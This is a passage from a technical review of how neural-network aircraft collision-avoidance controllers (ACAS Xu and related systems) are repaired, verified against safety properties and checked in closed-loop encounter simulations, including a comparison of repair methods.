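A more likely reason for the gap is that Boniol and colleagues used a different table. Theirs has 10 values of τ, 41 distances, 39 values for each angle and 12 for each speed. That makes nearly 90 million states per previous advisory and about 449 million in total, whereas the prototype's table had 120 million. The low agreement therefore reflects both the networks' errors and changes engineers made to the system after the prototype. Boniol and colleagues also do not say whether they tested each network only at its own value of τ. If they included other values, the networks would look worse than they are.

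Exact minimal repair changes an average of 0.17% of advisories on a uniform sample, which is far smaller than the differences between the original network and the certified table. Whatever causes those differences, a repair that stays close to the original network will not bring it close to the table.

### Whether the table satisfies the properties

If the table violates a property, no network can satisfy the property and match the table everywhere. Boniol and colleagues checked for such violations by converting each table into a **binary decision diagram**, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the bits that encode a state, with identical parts merged. The diagram gives the same advisory as the table for every entry. A program then combines it with a diagram of the property's inputs and a diagram of its forbidden advisories. If nothing satisfies all three, the property holds at every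 table entry.

Six of the ten properties held wherever they were tested: φ3, φ4, φ6, φ8, φ9 and φ10. The other four failed for some previous advisories:

| Property | Holds when the last advisory was | Fails when the last advisory was |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 and φ2 | weak left, weak right | COC, strong left, strong right |
| φ5 | COC, weak left, strong left | weak right, strong right |
| φ7 | COC, strong left, strong right | weak left, weak right |

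Repairs target φ7 on N1,9, where the last advisory was COC, and φ8 on N2,9, where it was weak left. The certified table satisfies both properties in those cases, so it does not rule out a repair that satisfies the property and still matches the table. When N2,9 violates φ8 at an input where the table has an entry, it also departs from the table.

The result for φ2 is harder to use because φ2, like φ1, concerns the COC score, while the diagrams store only the chosen advisory. Boniol and colleagues must have checked some substitute, but they do not explain what it was. φ1 and φ2 share an input box and have identical results, which suggests that the substitute was the same for both.

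The substitute probably required the table to advise COC throughout the box. The opposite requirement, that it never advise COC, is implausible because it would mean that after a weak turn the table never ends the alert for a slow intruder nine miles away. If the substitute was "always COC", the table satisfies the real φ2 after a weak left or weak right, because COC always has the lowest score there and so cannot have the highest. After a strong turn, the table advises another turn somewhere in the box, but COC could still have the second-lowest score. It is unknown whether the certified table violates φ2 in that case, or whether the prototype's table did.

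A mismatch with the table on φ2's inputs may not matter much for flight. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the ACAS Xu standard limits ground speed to 600 knots, while φ2 covers only an ownship flying at 678 knots or more, so all of φ2's inputs lie outside the conditions the certified system is built for. Boniol and colleagues still found counterexamples there, so their table presumably has entries for higher speeds.

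### Repairs tested against a public table

HorizontalCAS (HCAS) avoids the data problem because its tables are public. It is a simpler system, with 40 networks and fixed speeds for both aircraft, so each network has only three inputs: distance, bearing and the intruder's heading. HCAS selects the advisory with the highest score.

In the University of Padua master's thesis *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, Muraro (2025) repaired HCAS networks and measured their accuracy on table data before and after the repair. In each round, a verifier finds a violation, and a solver computes the smallest change to the five scores that would satisfy the property there. The program makes ten slightly varied training examples from the corrected output, adds them to the table data and trains the network for one pass. It repeats this until the verifier finds no more violations.

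Muraro's eight properties have their own numbering, so the table describes them instead of using those numbers. Each of the first five rows and the last two covers one property. A cycle is one pass of training followed by verification.

| Required advisory | Networks changed | Mean cycles | Mean fall in accuracy (points) | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong right, near intruder approaching from the left | 39 | 11.1 | 0.87 | 1.67 |
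| Strong left, near intruder approaching from the right | 5 | 13.0 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| COC, distant intruder on the left | 14 | 3.3 | 1.03 | 6.25 |
| COC, distant intruder on the right | 15 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| COC, distant intruder ahead | 40 | 6.7 | 1.18 | 9.07 |
| Those five, plus no COC for an intruder directly ahead | 40 | 13.9 | 1.29 | 8.08 |
| Strong left, nearby intruder on the right, after weak right | 8 | 44.4 | 2.02 | 6.23 |
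| Strong right, nearby intruder on the left, after weak left | 8 | 45.1 | 1.31 | 2.62 |

(The thesis's text gives the first average as "0.0087 percentage points", but its tables list accuracy as a fraction, so the fall is 0.87 points. The other averages have the same slip.)

Before repair, 36 of the 40 networks matched the lookup table on more than 98% of the data. Repairing the networks so that six properties could be proved at once lowered accuracy by an average of 1.29 percentage points, so a typical network made roughly twice as many errors after the repair as before it. Accuracy does not distinguish harmless errors, such as a turn that starts slightly early, from turns in the wrong direction.

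The largest losses probably come from the training rather than the properties. The network for a previous advisory of weak right and a τ of 10 seconds lost 9.07 points when Muraro enforced COC for a distant intruder ahead, but only 1.29 points when he enforced that property and five others together. Any network that satisfies all six properties also satisfies the first, so that property alone cannot require the larger loss. The loop stops as soon as verification succeeds, even if the last training pass left the network matching the table poorly. Running the loop several times and keeping the most accurate verified network would probably avoid the worst losses.

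Unlike the others, the last two properties conflict with the table. Muraro notes that both deviate from the training data, and they took three times as many cycles as any other property. The loop had to train the network on one answer from the table and another from the counterexamples. It succeeded, but the repaired network could not satisfy these properties and still match the table exactly.

Such a conflict barely affects accuracy over the whole table. Each HCAS network covers 53,792 table states (32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings). The property for weak right covers only one heading and about 16 bearings, which is about 1% of the states, and its limit on distance reduces that share further. Yet accuracy fell by 2.02 points, so at least half of the loss was outside the box where the property required a change.

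Each training set also has 53,792 examples, which suggests that it contains every state in the network's part of the table. Muraro's accuracy figures are therefore mostly or entirely for states the networks trained on. They measure how well a repaired network reproduces the table's entries, but not how it behaves between them.

### Keeping the table as a fallback

Another approach, which Christensen and colleagues call a safety net, is to keep the table's entries wherever the network gets them wrong. They train a network, run it on every state in the table, and store the correct advisory for each state where it errs. In use, the system first looks for the current state among the stored entries and runs the network only if it finds no match.

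Christensen and colleagues' HCAS networks match the table at 99.65% of states on average, which leaves about 7,500 of the 2.15 million entries to store. The networks and stored entries together take up 4.76 MiB. They trained these networks from scratch and did not repair them for any safety property, so the 99.65% figure measures compression and doesn't show the effect of repair.

The networks agree closely with the table partly because they are trained to predict only the best advisory, not the scores of all five. Christensen and colleagues found that this reduces errors. However, the networks' outputs no longer estimate the table's scores, which the system needs in order to average over uncertain states.

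The combined system matches the table exactly, but only at the table's states. It moves any other input to the nearest table state before choosing an advisory. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues also describe, covered the space between entries. It divided the inputs into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes, used verifiers to check whether the network's advisories in each box were consistent with the table's, and stored table entries for the boxes that failed. Its two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, but the experiment covered only a τ of zero and one speed for each aircraft.

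A safety net could also sit behind a repaired network, so that fidelity lost in the repair would require more memory instead of causing wrong advice. Muraro's six-property repair lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, which corresponds to about 700 extra safety-net entries per network. At 210 bytes per entry, as in Christensen and colleagues' program, these would add about 6 MB for all 40 networks.

Decision diagrams may make the network unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues built five diagrams that reproduce every advisory in the five tables. Together the diagrams take up 11.9 MB, well within the 120 MB available in older avionics, while each table takes up 944 MB. On a desktop computer, a diagram took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.58 for a network. But the diagrams contain no scores, so they handle only one intruder at a time, and Boniol and colleagues expect that adding the scores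 would make them much larger.

Every design that falls back on the table also restores the table's violations. If a repair makes an HCAS network advise a strong left turn where the table has a different advisory, a safety net will treat the repaired advisory as an error and replace it. To keep the property, the designer would have to leave those entries out of the safety net or apply an override after it. Either way, the system would depart from the table there.

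## Whether repair removes unsafe encounters

A property constrains a network's output at one moment, but a collision results from a minute or more of decisions, each of which changes the next input. To conclude that repair makes encounters safe, we have to assume that:

- the repaired network satisfies its properties at every input in their boxes
- near mid-air collisions happen only when a network issues advisories that the properties forbid
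- the repair leaves advisories outside the boxes unchanged

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Existing methods can satisfy the properties everywhere without side effects, for example by overriding only the outputs that violate them. Whether repair removes unsafe encounters therefore depends mainly on whether forbidden advisories cause the collisions.

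### What the violations do to a flight

φ2 accounts for 34 of the 36 known violations. A network that violates it is advising a turn because of a distant, almost stationary aircraft, and in most directions that turn is needless. But a repair doesn't have to remove the turn, since an override can satisfy φ2 without changing any advisory. With one intruder whose position is known exactly, every encounter then unfolds as it did before the repair, including any that end in a collision.

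φ7 and φ8 apply to networks for a τ of 100 seconds. In the simulations by Bak and Tran, which pick the network with the nearest τ, these networks run only when the aircraft have more than 90 seconds before they lose vertical separation. A violation of either property is an unwanted turn, but about 90 more advisories follow before the aircraft can collide, so the later networks would have to fail too.

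A needless turn can put an aircraft on a collision course it wasn't on before, so these faults could matter in principle.

### The properties for close encounters

φ3, φ4, φ5 and φ9 cover intruders within 7,000 feet. None of them is among the 36 violations that Dong and colleagues list, so the networks already satisfied them and repair has nothing to correct there.

Satisfying the safety properties also does little to show that a network avoids collisions. φ3 rules out COC when two aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and approaching head-on at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. They will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft flying at 980 feet per second only about 25 feet sideways. φ3 also covers only about one part in 40 million of a network's input range.

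Forbidding the last bad action is not enough when the mistake happened many steps earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. The car has not hit anything yet, but no available action will keep it safe.

Boxes also describe collision courses poorly, because a box gives each input its own range, whereas a collision course depends on how the bearing, the heading and the two speeds combine. A property can include such a relation. Boniol and colleagues proved that the certified lookup table always advises COC when an intruder almost directly behind, on a nearly parallel course, is no faster than the ownship. The original ten properties contain no comparison between the two speeds, but *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic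 Logic* (2024) derives properties from the aircraft's motion.

### Searching backwards from collisions

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues noted in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) that no one had proved that the ACAS Xu networks avoid a collision from every starting state. Bak and Tran tried to prove it and found collisions instead.

Bak and Tran made the task easy for the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed, knows the intruder's exact position, and follows each advisory perfectly and immediately. Bak and Tran check for collisions once a second. Real conditions are much harder, so a failure under these assumptions is strong evidence of a fault in the advisories themselves.

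The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all possible NMAC states into small pieces. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading, which gave 1,267,200 pieces. These also cover every possible last advisory, for aircraft that stay at the same altitude and for aircraft that are losing vertical separation.
2. Take one piece and rewind the aircraft by one second. The motion during a single advisory is linear, so this gives the exact set of states that could have led there.
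3. Keep only the states in which the network would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that piece. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

Step 3 would normally require analysing the network over a continuous set of inputs. Bak and Tran avoid this by changing the system slightly with **state quantisation**, which rounds the relative position, heading and speeds to the middle of a grid cell before the network runs. Every state in a cell then gets the same advisory, so running the network once is enough to find it.

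The rounded system can behave differently from the original, so whenever the search finds an unsafe encounter, Bak and Tran replay its starting state with the original, unrounded networks. If the replay produces no collision, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again. They prove that this process ends by either showing that the rounded system is safe or finding a collision in the original system. Such a collision shows that the original networks fail under the stated assumptions, but a safety proof for the rounded system does not establish whether the original networks are safe.

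### Four unsafe encounters

The first attempt usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail:

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration (s) | Final distance (ft) | Distance with no turns (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate turn, same altitude | 140 | 1,113 | 58 | 309 | about 490 |
| Intruder from behind, same altitude | 114 | 1,100 | 61 | 254 | about 4,260 |
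| Fast ownship, different altitudes | 964 | 1,198 | 75 | 499 | about 56,000 |
| Slower intruder, same altitude | 111 | 390 | 157 | 471 | about 75 |

The last column comes from a straight-line calculation, not from the paper. The calculation uses the published starting states and assumes the ownship never turns. For aircraft at different altitudes, the column gives the distance between them when they lose vertical separation, and for the others it gives their closest approach.

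In the second encounter, the ownship was already clear of the intruder's path, and the network steered it back. Bak and Tran use this case to criticise the usual measure of collision risk, which compares the number of NMACs in simulations with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

The third encounter is a similar failure. The network began a weak right turn 70 seconds before the aircraft lost vertical separation and kept turning right until the end. Bak and Tran suggest that stopping the turn a few seconds earlier could have avoided the collision. Without the turn, the aircraft would have been nine nautical miles apart. φ7 would not have prevented this needless early turn, because it forbids only strong turns, and only in N1,9, while this was a weak turn from N1,7.

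(The third encounter needs rechecking for another reason. Bak and Tran give the sixth value of τ as 50 seconds, where other papers give 40, and their simulation switches networks accordingly. The same-altitude encounters are unaffected because they use only the networks for a τ of zero.)

In the first encounter, the network began turning as soon as the intruder came into range. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range might help. A shorter turn, with ten seconds of weak right followed by straight flight, would have kept the aircraft more than 1,000 feet apart.

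In the fourth encounter, the network issued 86 weak left advisories in a row, then switched to strong right just as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship. At that moment, the angle θ jumped from −179 to +179 degrees, from one end of the network's input range to the other, although the intruder had barely moved relative to the ownship. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. φ6 requires the same advisory, COC, at both ends of the range, but only from N1,1 and only when the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away. So it did not cover this encounter, in which N2,1 was running and the intruder was about 4,900 feet away.

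No state in any of these four encounters lies in the box of any of the ten properties:

- φ1 to φ4 require an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second, faster than in any of the four.
- φ5 and φ6 apply only to N1,1 when the aircraft have almost exactly opposite headings, which they did not have when N1,1 was running.
- φ7, φ8 and φ10 apply to networks that never ran.
- φ9 applies to N3,3, which ran once, but with the intruder behind the ownship rather than ahead.

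So if a repair made every network satisfy every property and changed nothing else, these four collisions would happen as before. Collisions also have causes other than the advisories that the properties forbid.

### Violations where the system was already safe

Many of the unsafe encounters involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with a fast ownship. They proved that the rounded system is safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, whatever the intruder's speed. The proof covered 3.7 million pieces and took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. When they lowered the ownship's speed range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found the third collision in the table.

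φ2 applies only when the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Both aircraft keep a constant speed in this model, so the proof covers every encounter that passes through φ2's box. In the rounded system, violations of φ2 therefore never lead to a collision, and repairing them cannot prevent one. The proof does not cover violations that fall between the centres of the grid cells, and for aircraft at different altitudes it depends on the questionable value of τ. Still, a repair of φ2 changes the networks at speeds where they already seem to work, so it has little to gain there and could make them worse.

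Other studies also found networks that fail single-step tests but avoid collisions. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* tested ten encounters in which two aircraft at the same altitude start on a collision course. In each one, the ownship could start anywhere in an area 10,000 feet by 400 feet, and the paper computed every position it could reach. Two verification tools proved all ten encounters safe. The encounters used five unrepaired networks, four of which violate φ2.

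These proofs are consistent with the collisions that Bak and Tran found. Each of the ten encounters has fixed speeds, and in all but one, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction. The networks also issue a new advisory every two seconds instead of every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that the tests are not meant to cover every situation.

*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian et al., 2020) reports a similar result for a related system, ACAS sXu. Small changes to the input could sometimes change those networks' advisories, but the aircraft avoided collisions in the closed-loop analysis.

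### How often the unrepaired networks fail

Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, with 100 batches for aircraft at the same altitude and 100 for aircraft at different altitudes. Collisions averaged 17.07 per same-altitude batch and 0.07 per different-altitude batch. If the ownship never turned, about one same-altitude encounter in 390 would bring the aircraft within 500 feet, or roughly 3,800 per batch. The networks therefore prevent more than 99% of these collisions, and a repair that slightly degraded the networks elsewhere could easily cause more collisions than it removed.

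The simulations also limit what repairing φ7 and φ8 could achieve. The networks for a τ of 100 seconds never run when the aircraft are at the same altitude. All 100 batches at different altitudes produced only about seven collisions, against about 1,700 at the same altitude. Even if violations of φ7 and φ8 caused all seven, removing them would barely change the total. (Real traffic would not contain equal numbers of the two kinds of encounter.)

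In the same-altitude collisions, the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder averaged 998. (The paper's text calls the intruder slow and the ownship fast, but its figures show the reverse.) φ2 instead covers a fast ownship and a nearly stationary intruder.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned this kind of simulation into a benchmark with eight tests. Each test fixes some of the starting conditions and varies others, and they ran each one a million times. With the aircraft at the same altitude and everything varied at random, there were 8 collisions. When only the speeds varied and the rest of the starting state was fixed, there were 5,963. (The paper's caption describes the rates as collisions per million, but they only make sense as percentages.)

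The intruder flew straight in those runs. When it turned constantly, the fully random test produced 411 to 599 collisions, depending on the turn. Sheikhi and Bak believe that current verification tools cannot prove the fully random case safe, even with an intruder that flies straight.

### What side effects could do to an encounter

Many repairs change advisories outside the boxes. Exact minimal repair changed an average of 0.17% of advisories on a random sample. If each advisory in an encounter had that chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one change in 60 decisions would be

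1 − (1 − 0.0017)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10.

So about one encounter in ten would include a changed advisory. With the median of 0.5% that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report for SpecRepair, it would be about one in four. With refined ART's average of 3.77%, it would be nine in ten.

These are illustrations rather than predictions, because the assumptions are doubtful. The state of an encounter changes little from one second to the next, so changed advisories probably occur several seconds in a row. Fewer encounters would then be affected, but each would have more changed advisories. The 0.17% also comes from inputs spread evenly over the whole range. An encounter that leads to a turn, however, has to cross a border between advisories, where even a small change in the scores can change the advisory.

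Many decisions also come from networks that did not need repair. Of the networks used when the previous advisory was COC, only N1,9 is among the 35 unsafe ones. When the aircraft are at the same altitude, N1,1 makes every decision up to and including the first turn, so repair cannot affect the encounter if the original system never advises a turn. In the encounter with the slower intruder, N1,1 made the first 56 decisions.

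A single changed advisory can still matter. Replacing a weak turn with COC for one second changes the ownship's heading by 1.5 degrees. At 650 feet per second, this puts the ownship about 850 feet from its original path after 50 seconds, unless later advisories correct for it. The changed advisory also determines which network runs next.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues saw this kind of effect when they ran the same ten encounters in two tools. Small differences between the tools led to different advisories in two of the encounters. In one of those two, the ownship's position differed by up to about 1,100 feet, although the encounter was safe in both tools.

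A changed advisory could prevent a collision as easily as cause one. In the second encounter in the table, almost any change that kept the ownship from turning back would have helped.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have rerun an encounter analysis on repaired ACAS Xu networks. Bauer-Marquart et al. and Boetius et al. compare the advisories and scores of the repaired and original networks. Kresse et al. consider whole encounters when repairing controllers, but they test their method on cruise control, a docking task and a car.

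The experiment would be fairly easy because the code for both the backward search and the benchmark is public. The simplest test is to replay the four known collisions with each set of repaired networks, which should take seconds.

A larger test would simulate the same random encounters with the original and the repaired networks, and count the collisions that the repair removed and added. With the original networks, about 110 of ten million same-altitude encounters would end in a collision. For each encounter whose outcome changed, the simulation should record the first advisory that differed and whether it occurred inside a property's box. This would separate the effect of correcting a violation from side effects elsewhere.

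The backward search should also be repeated for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. If the proof that succeeded for the original network fails for the repaired one, and a replay confirms the collision, the repair has introduced that collision.

The comparison also needs to include the original networks with an override and the lookup table. If an aircraft that follows the table also collides in one of these encounters, the fault lies in the table's logic, and making a network match the table more closely will not help.

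Boniol and colleagues have the certified ACAS Xu tables and could run that comparison. Others could begin with HCAS, whose tables are public. Bak and Tran checked the larger ACAS Xu networks at the aircraft speeds HCAS uses in about a minute, so checking the HCAS networks that Muraro repaired should be quick.

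## Repair aimed at the whole encounter

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call the ACAS Xu properties sanity checks, which should hold but do not guarantee safety over time. A repair can target collisions directly in two ways. One is to derive the property from the aircraft's equations of motion, so that an advisory counts as faulty if it removes the last way to avoid a collision. The other is to simulate or analyse whole encounters during the repair.

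### Always keeping a way out

A car approaching a slower one makes a simple example, which Kresse and colleagues use as a benchmark. Let p be the gap in metres and v the closing speed in metres per second. In the benchmark, braking can reduce v by up to 100 metres per second every second, so the car can avoid a crash if

p > v²/200.

At a closing speed of 60 metres per second, the car needs a gap of more than 18 metres to avoid a crash. Suppose the gap is 20 metres and the controller makes a new decision every tenth of a second. If the car coasts until the next decision, the gap falls to 14 metres while the closing speed stays at 60. The cars haven't touched, but a crash is now unavoidable. If the car brakes fully instead, the gap falls to 14.5 metres and the closing speed to 50, at which it needs only 12.5 metres. Any braking above about 65% of the maximum leaves the car able to avoid a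 crash.

For aircraft, let C be a set of states from which the system can avoid a collision indefinitely. The rule is that in every state in C, the network must choose an advisory that

- causes no collision before the next decision, and
- leaves the aircraft in C when that decision comes.

An encounter that starts in C is therefore still in C one second later, where the rule again permits at least one advisory. The same holds at every later second, so the encounter never ends in a collision. Because the rule constrains only one decision at a time, a verifier can check it and a repair method can enforce it, just like φ2 or φ8. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates a proven theorem of this form for the vertical advisories of ACAS X.

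The guarantee depends on the assumptions used to calculate C, such as how quickly the pilot responds and how the intruder may move. It does not cover encounters that start outside C.

### Vertical advisories that remove the way out

Researchers have checked networks against such rules for VerticalCAS, an open-source system modelled on the airliner version of ACAS X. It issues advisories to climb, descend or avoid doing either, and has nine networks, one for each previous advisory.

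In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) call an advisory "safeable" if a strong climb or descent one second later could still avoid the intruder. They searched for inputs where a network gives an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists. The unsafe regions have curved boundaries, which they approximated with straight lines that made the regions slightly larger. Of 42,032 searches, 3,957 found a counterexample, most often where the network's advisory was "clear of conflict". Some may be false alarms caused by the enlarged regions.

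Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer avoided this problem in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They started from a rule for vertical advisories that earlier researchers had proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs that control moving objects. Their method also approximates the curves at first, but then uses the exact rule to check every region that the verifier flags.

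For intruders in level flight, two of the eight networks tested always obeyed the rule. Each of the other six broke it in 5,259 to 49,428 regions. In one case, a network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at least that fast. The reversal led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later, which a different advisory would have avoided.

The two successful networks do not make the system safe, because they run only after a "do not climb" or "do not descend" advisory, and their next advisory can switch the system to one of the six networks that failed. The argument for the whole encounter holds only if every network that might run satisfies the rule.

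The analysis also ignored clear-of-conflict advisories, so a network that always advised clear of conflict would pass. This is a stated limit of the verification result, but a repair that used the same specification could produce such a network. A repair specification would therefore also have to define when clear of conflict is allowed.

Both studies find faults or prove their absence, but neither repairs a network. Their results could still help with repair. Teuber and colleagues list all the faulty regions, and REASSURE needs such a list to patch a whole property.

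### Following the aircraft forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer calculate where encounters can lead without first deriving a rule. They divide the possible states into small cells and use a verifier to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. Starting from the limits of the system's range, they calculate which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeat this until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If that set never includes a near mid-air collision, the system is safe for all time, provided the aircraft move as assumed.

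HorizontalCAS provably keeps the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart when the ownship flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, provided the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. The proof failed when the turn rates had slightly more variation, when the aircraft flew at equal speeds, and when the measured position could be wrong by 5% of the distance. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so these failures do not show that the real system is unsafe.

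To make the system more robust, Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the penalty for alerts, computed a new lookup table and trained new networks on it instead of repairing the existing ones. The new networks were safe even when both aircraft's turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second, but they issued more alerts.

The final set of reachable cells could serve as a repair specification, although they did not use it that way. A repaired network would keep the guarantee if every advisory it could give from a cell in the set led only to cells in the set. Checking this would take a single pass through the cells.

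### Repairing one state while protecting others

Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Safe-by-Repair* (2022), correct a controller at one state that leads to an unsafe state, while preserving its safety from a separate set of starting states. Their method requires a **two-level lattice** network. Such a network calculates a list of linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of those minimums:

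output = maxⱼ minᵢ (wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where i ranges over the functions in group j.

Each linear function has its own weights, so the repair can find the function that produced the bad command and change it directly. In an ordinary network like those in ACAS Xu, many linear regions share the same weights.

The repair solves two optimisation problems. The first finds the smallest change to the faulty function that makes the next state safe. The second adjusts the other functions so that the network still selects the corrected one at that state. Both problems limit the size of the weights, which limits how far the system can move from the protected starting states within a fixed number of steps. If it cannot reach the unsafe area within that distance, the original guarantee for those starting states still holds.

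They tested this on a simulated four-wheel car whose controller they had deliberately trained on some bad examples. The repair took about eight seconds, and the car then avoided the unsafe area in a 50-step simulation from the faulty state.

The experiment barely tests whether the method preserves safety elsewhere. The guarantee covers seven steps of 0.01 seconds, and at 0.3 metres per second the car travels about two centimetres in that time. The protected starting states are at least 3.25 metres from the unsafe area, so no steering command could have broken the guarantee.

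### Starting simulations from unsafe states

Yang and colleagues adapted their exact repair method to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards in simulation. They tested it on a simulated rocket landing on a barge, where the controller sets the main engine's power and angle and the side thrusters. The two properties require the controller to push back when the rocket is leaning 6 to 20 degrees to one side and rotating further that way.

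As with ACAS Xu, their program computes every unsafe input and takes the corners of the unsafe pieces. Here, each corner becomes the starting state of a simulated landing. If the controller takes an unsafe action, it receives a penalty equal to the lowest reward from its original training. The controller then trains on a mix of old and new landings, and the program repeats the analysis until no unsafe inputs remain.

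Yang and colleagues repaired three controllers five times each. All 15 repairs succeeded, each taking 5 to 44 minutes. Average reward rose in 11 of the 15 repairs, and the changes ranged from −16.5% to +8.8%. Yang and colleagues describe the losses as trivial, but a 16.5% loss is not trivial, and it was avoidable, since another repair of the same controller raised its reward by 8.5%.

The simulations influence how the controller learns, but the proof covers only the two single-step properties, not whether the rocket will land safely. The evidence for safe landing is the average reward over 1,000 test landings, which could be high even if a few of them ended in crashes.

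*Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) proposes adding a model that predicts the results of a robot's commands, so that a repair can constrain predicted collisions as well as the commands themselves.

### Repairs with a proof for the whole run

ReachECO, by Kresse and colleagues, comes closest to what ACAS Xu needs. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and assign one action to each cell. It follows all possible runs forwards until one might become unsafe, then looks for another action that would prevent this. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier, so ReachECO goes back a step and tries again. A solver then chooses an action for each cell that satisfies all the corrections found so far, and the forward analysis resumes.

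They repaired five cruise controllers, which had crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated drives. None of the repaired controllers crashed, and each came with a proof of safety for an unlimited time. Kresse and colleagues also compared ReachECO with methods that use single-step repair or further training:

| Repair method | Given the stopping-distance rule? | Proved safe? | Time (seconds) | States where the action changed |
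|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8.2% |
| Retraining, checked by Teuber and colleagues' verifier | yes | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% |
| REASSURE patches | yes | no | 88 | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | no | yes | 19 | 12.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning | no | no | 47 | 41.4% |

The retraining result shows that single-step repair can make a whole run safe if the repair specification comes from the system's motion. REASSURE changed the fewest states, but the verifier could not check its patched network. The percentages are only roughly comparable because ReachECO started from a different kind of controller, and most of its controllers crashed more often before repair.

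In the car benchmark with obstacles, 1,000 simulated runs of the original controller were safe, but the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and completed the proof. Those changes may have removed a rare fault, or they may have been needed only because the analysis overestimates where the car can go.

### Obstacles for ACAS Xu

Repairing one ACAS Xu network can cause another to run in situations where it never ran before. A rule derived from the aircraft's motion solves this problem if all 45 networks satisfy it, because the rule then holds whichever network runs next.

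*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar handover when a new obstacle appears after a system is in use. Its safety proof uses a barrier certificate, a function that is positive in every unsafe state and cannot become positive during a run that starts safely. The method repairs this function near the obstacle, changes the controller there if necessary, and checks that the guarantee still holds when the system enters or leaves the repaired area. It succeeded in every test on four benchmarks, with an average reward loss of 16.2%. ACAS Xu would need a similar check for every switch between networks.

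The number of inputs is another obstacle. With both speeds fixed, Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours. Using ten values for each speed would multiply both figures by 100, to 7.4 billion cells and about two and a half processor-years. ACAS Xu's networks are also larger, so each check would probably take longer. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) reduce the number of cells by splitting only those where the network might give more than one advisory.

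The intruder's motion may be the hardest part. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats an encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. But Julian and Kochenderfer point out that an intruder with as much speed and turning ability as the ownship could chase it into a collision. ACAS Xu has to handle an ownship at 100 feet per second and an intruder at 1,200, so a rule that allowed for every possible manoeuvre might leave few states from which the ownship could avoid a collision. A useful rule has to assume limits on how the intruder turns, and its guarantee no longer holds if the intruder exceeds them.

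Sydney Katz's team instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of a collision. This suits uncertain motion better, because one very unlikely manoeuvre no longer makes the whole system count as unsafe. But it complicates single-step repair, because small risks add up. If each advisory had an independent 0.1% risk of collision, 60 advisories would have a combined risk of about 6%. So a repair would have to limit the total risk from each state onwards.

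The best case to repair first is probably aircraft at the same altitude, where Bak and Tran found nearly all their random collisions. Only the five networks for a τ of zero are used in that case. Rounding the inputs, as Bak and Tran do, would turn these networks into the kind of controller that ReachECO can repair, but the aircraft would then have to use the rounded inputs in flight. At Bak and Tran's first grid spacing, each network would have between one and two billion cells, compared with at least 330 million in the largest controller that Kresse and colleagues repaired.

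If researchers can derive a reliable rule for turns, an override could enforce it without any repair to the network. But the aircraft would have to check the rule at every decision, which a repaired network would not require.
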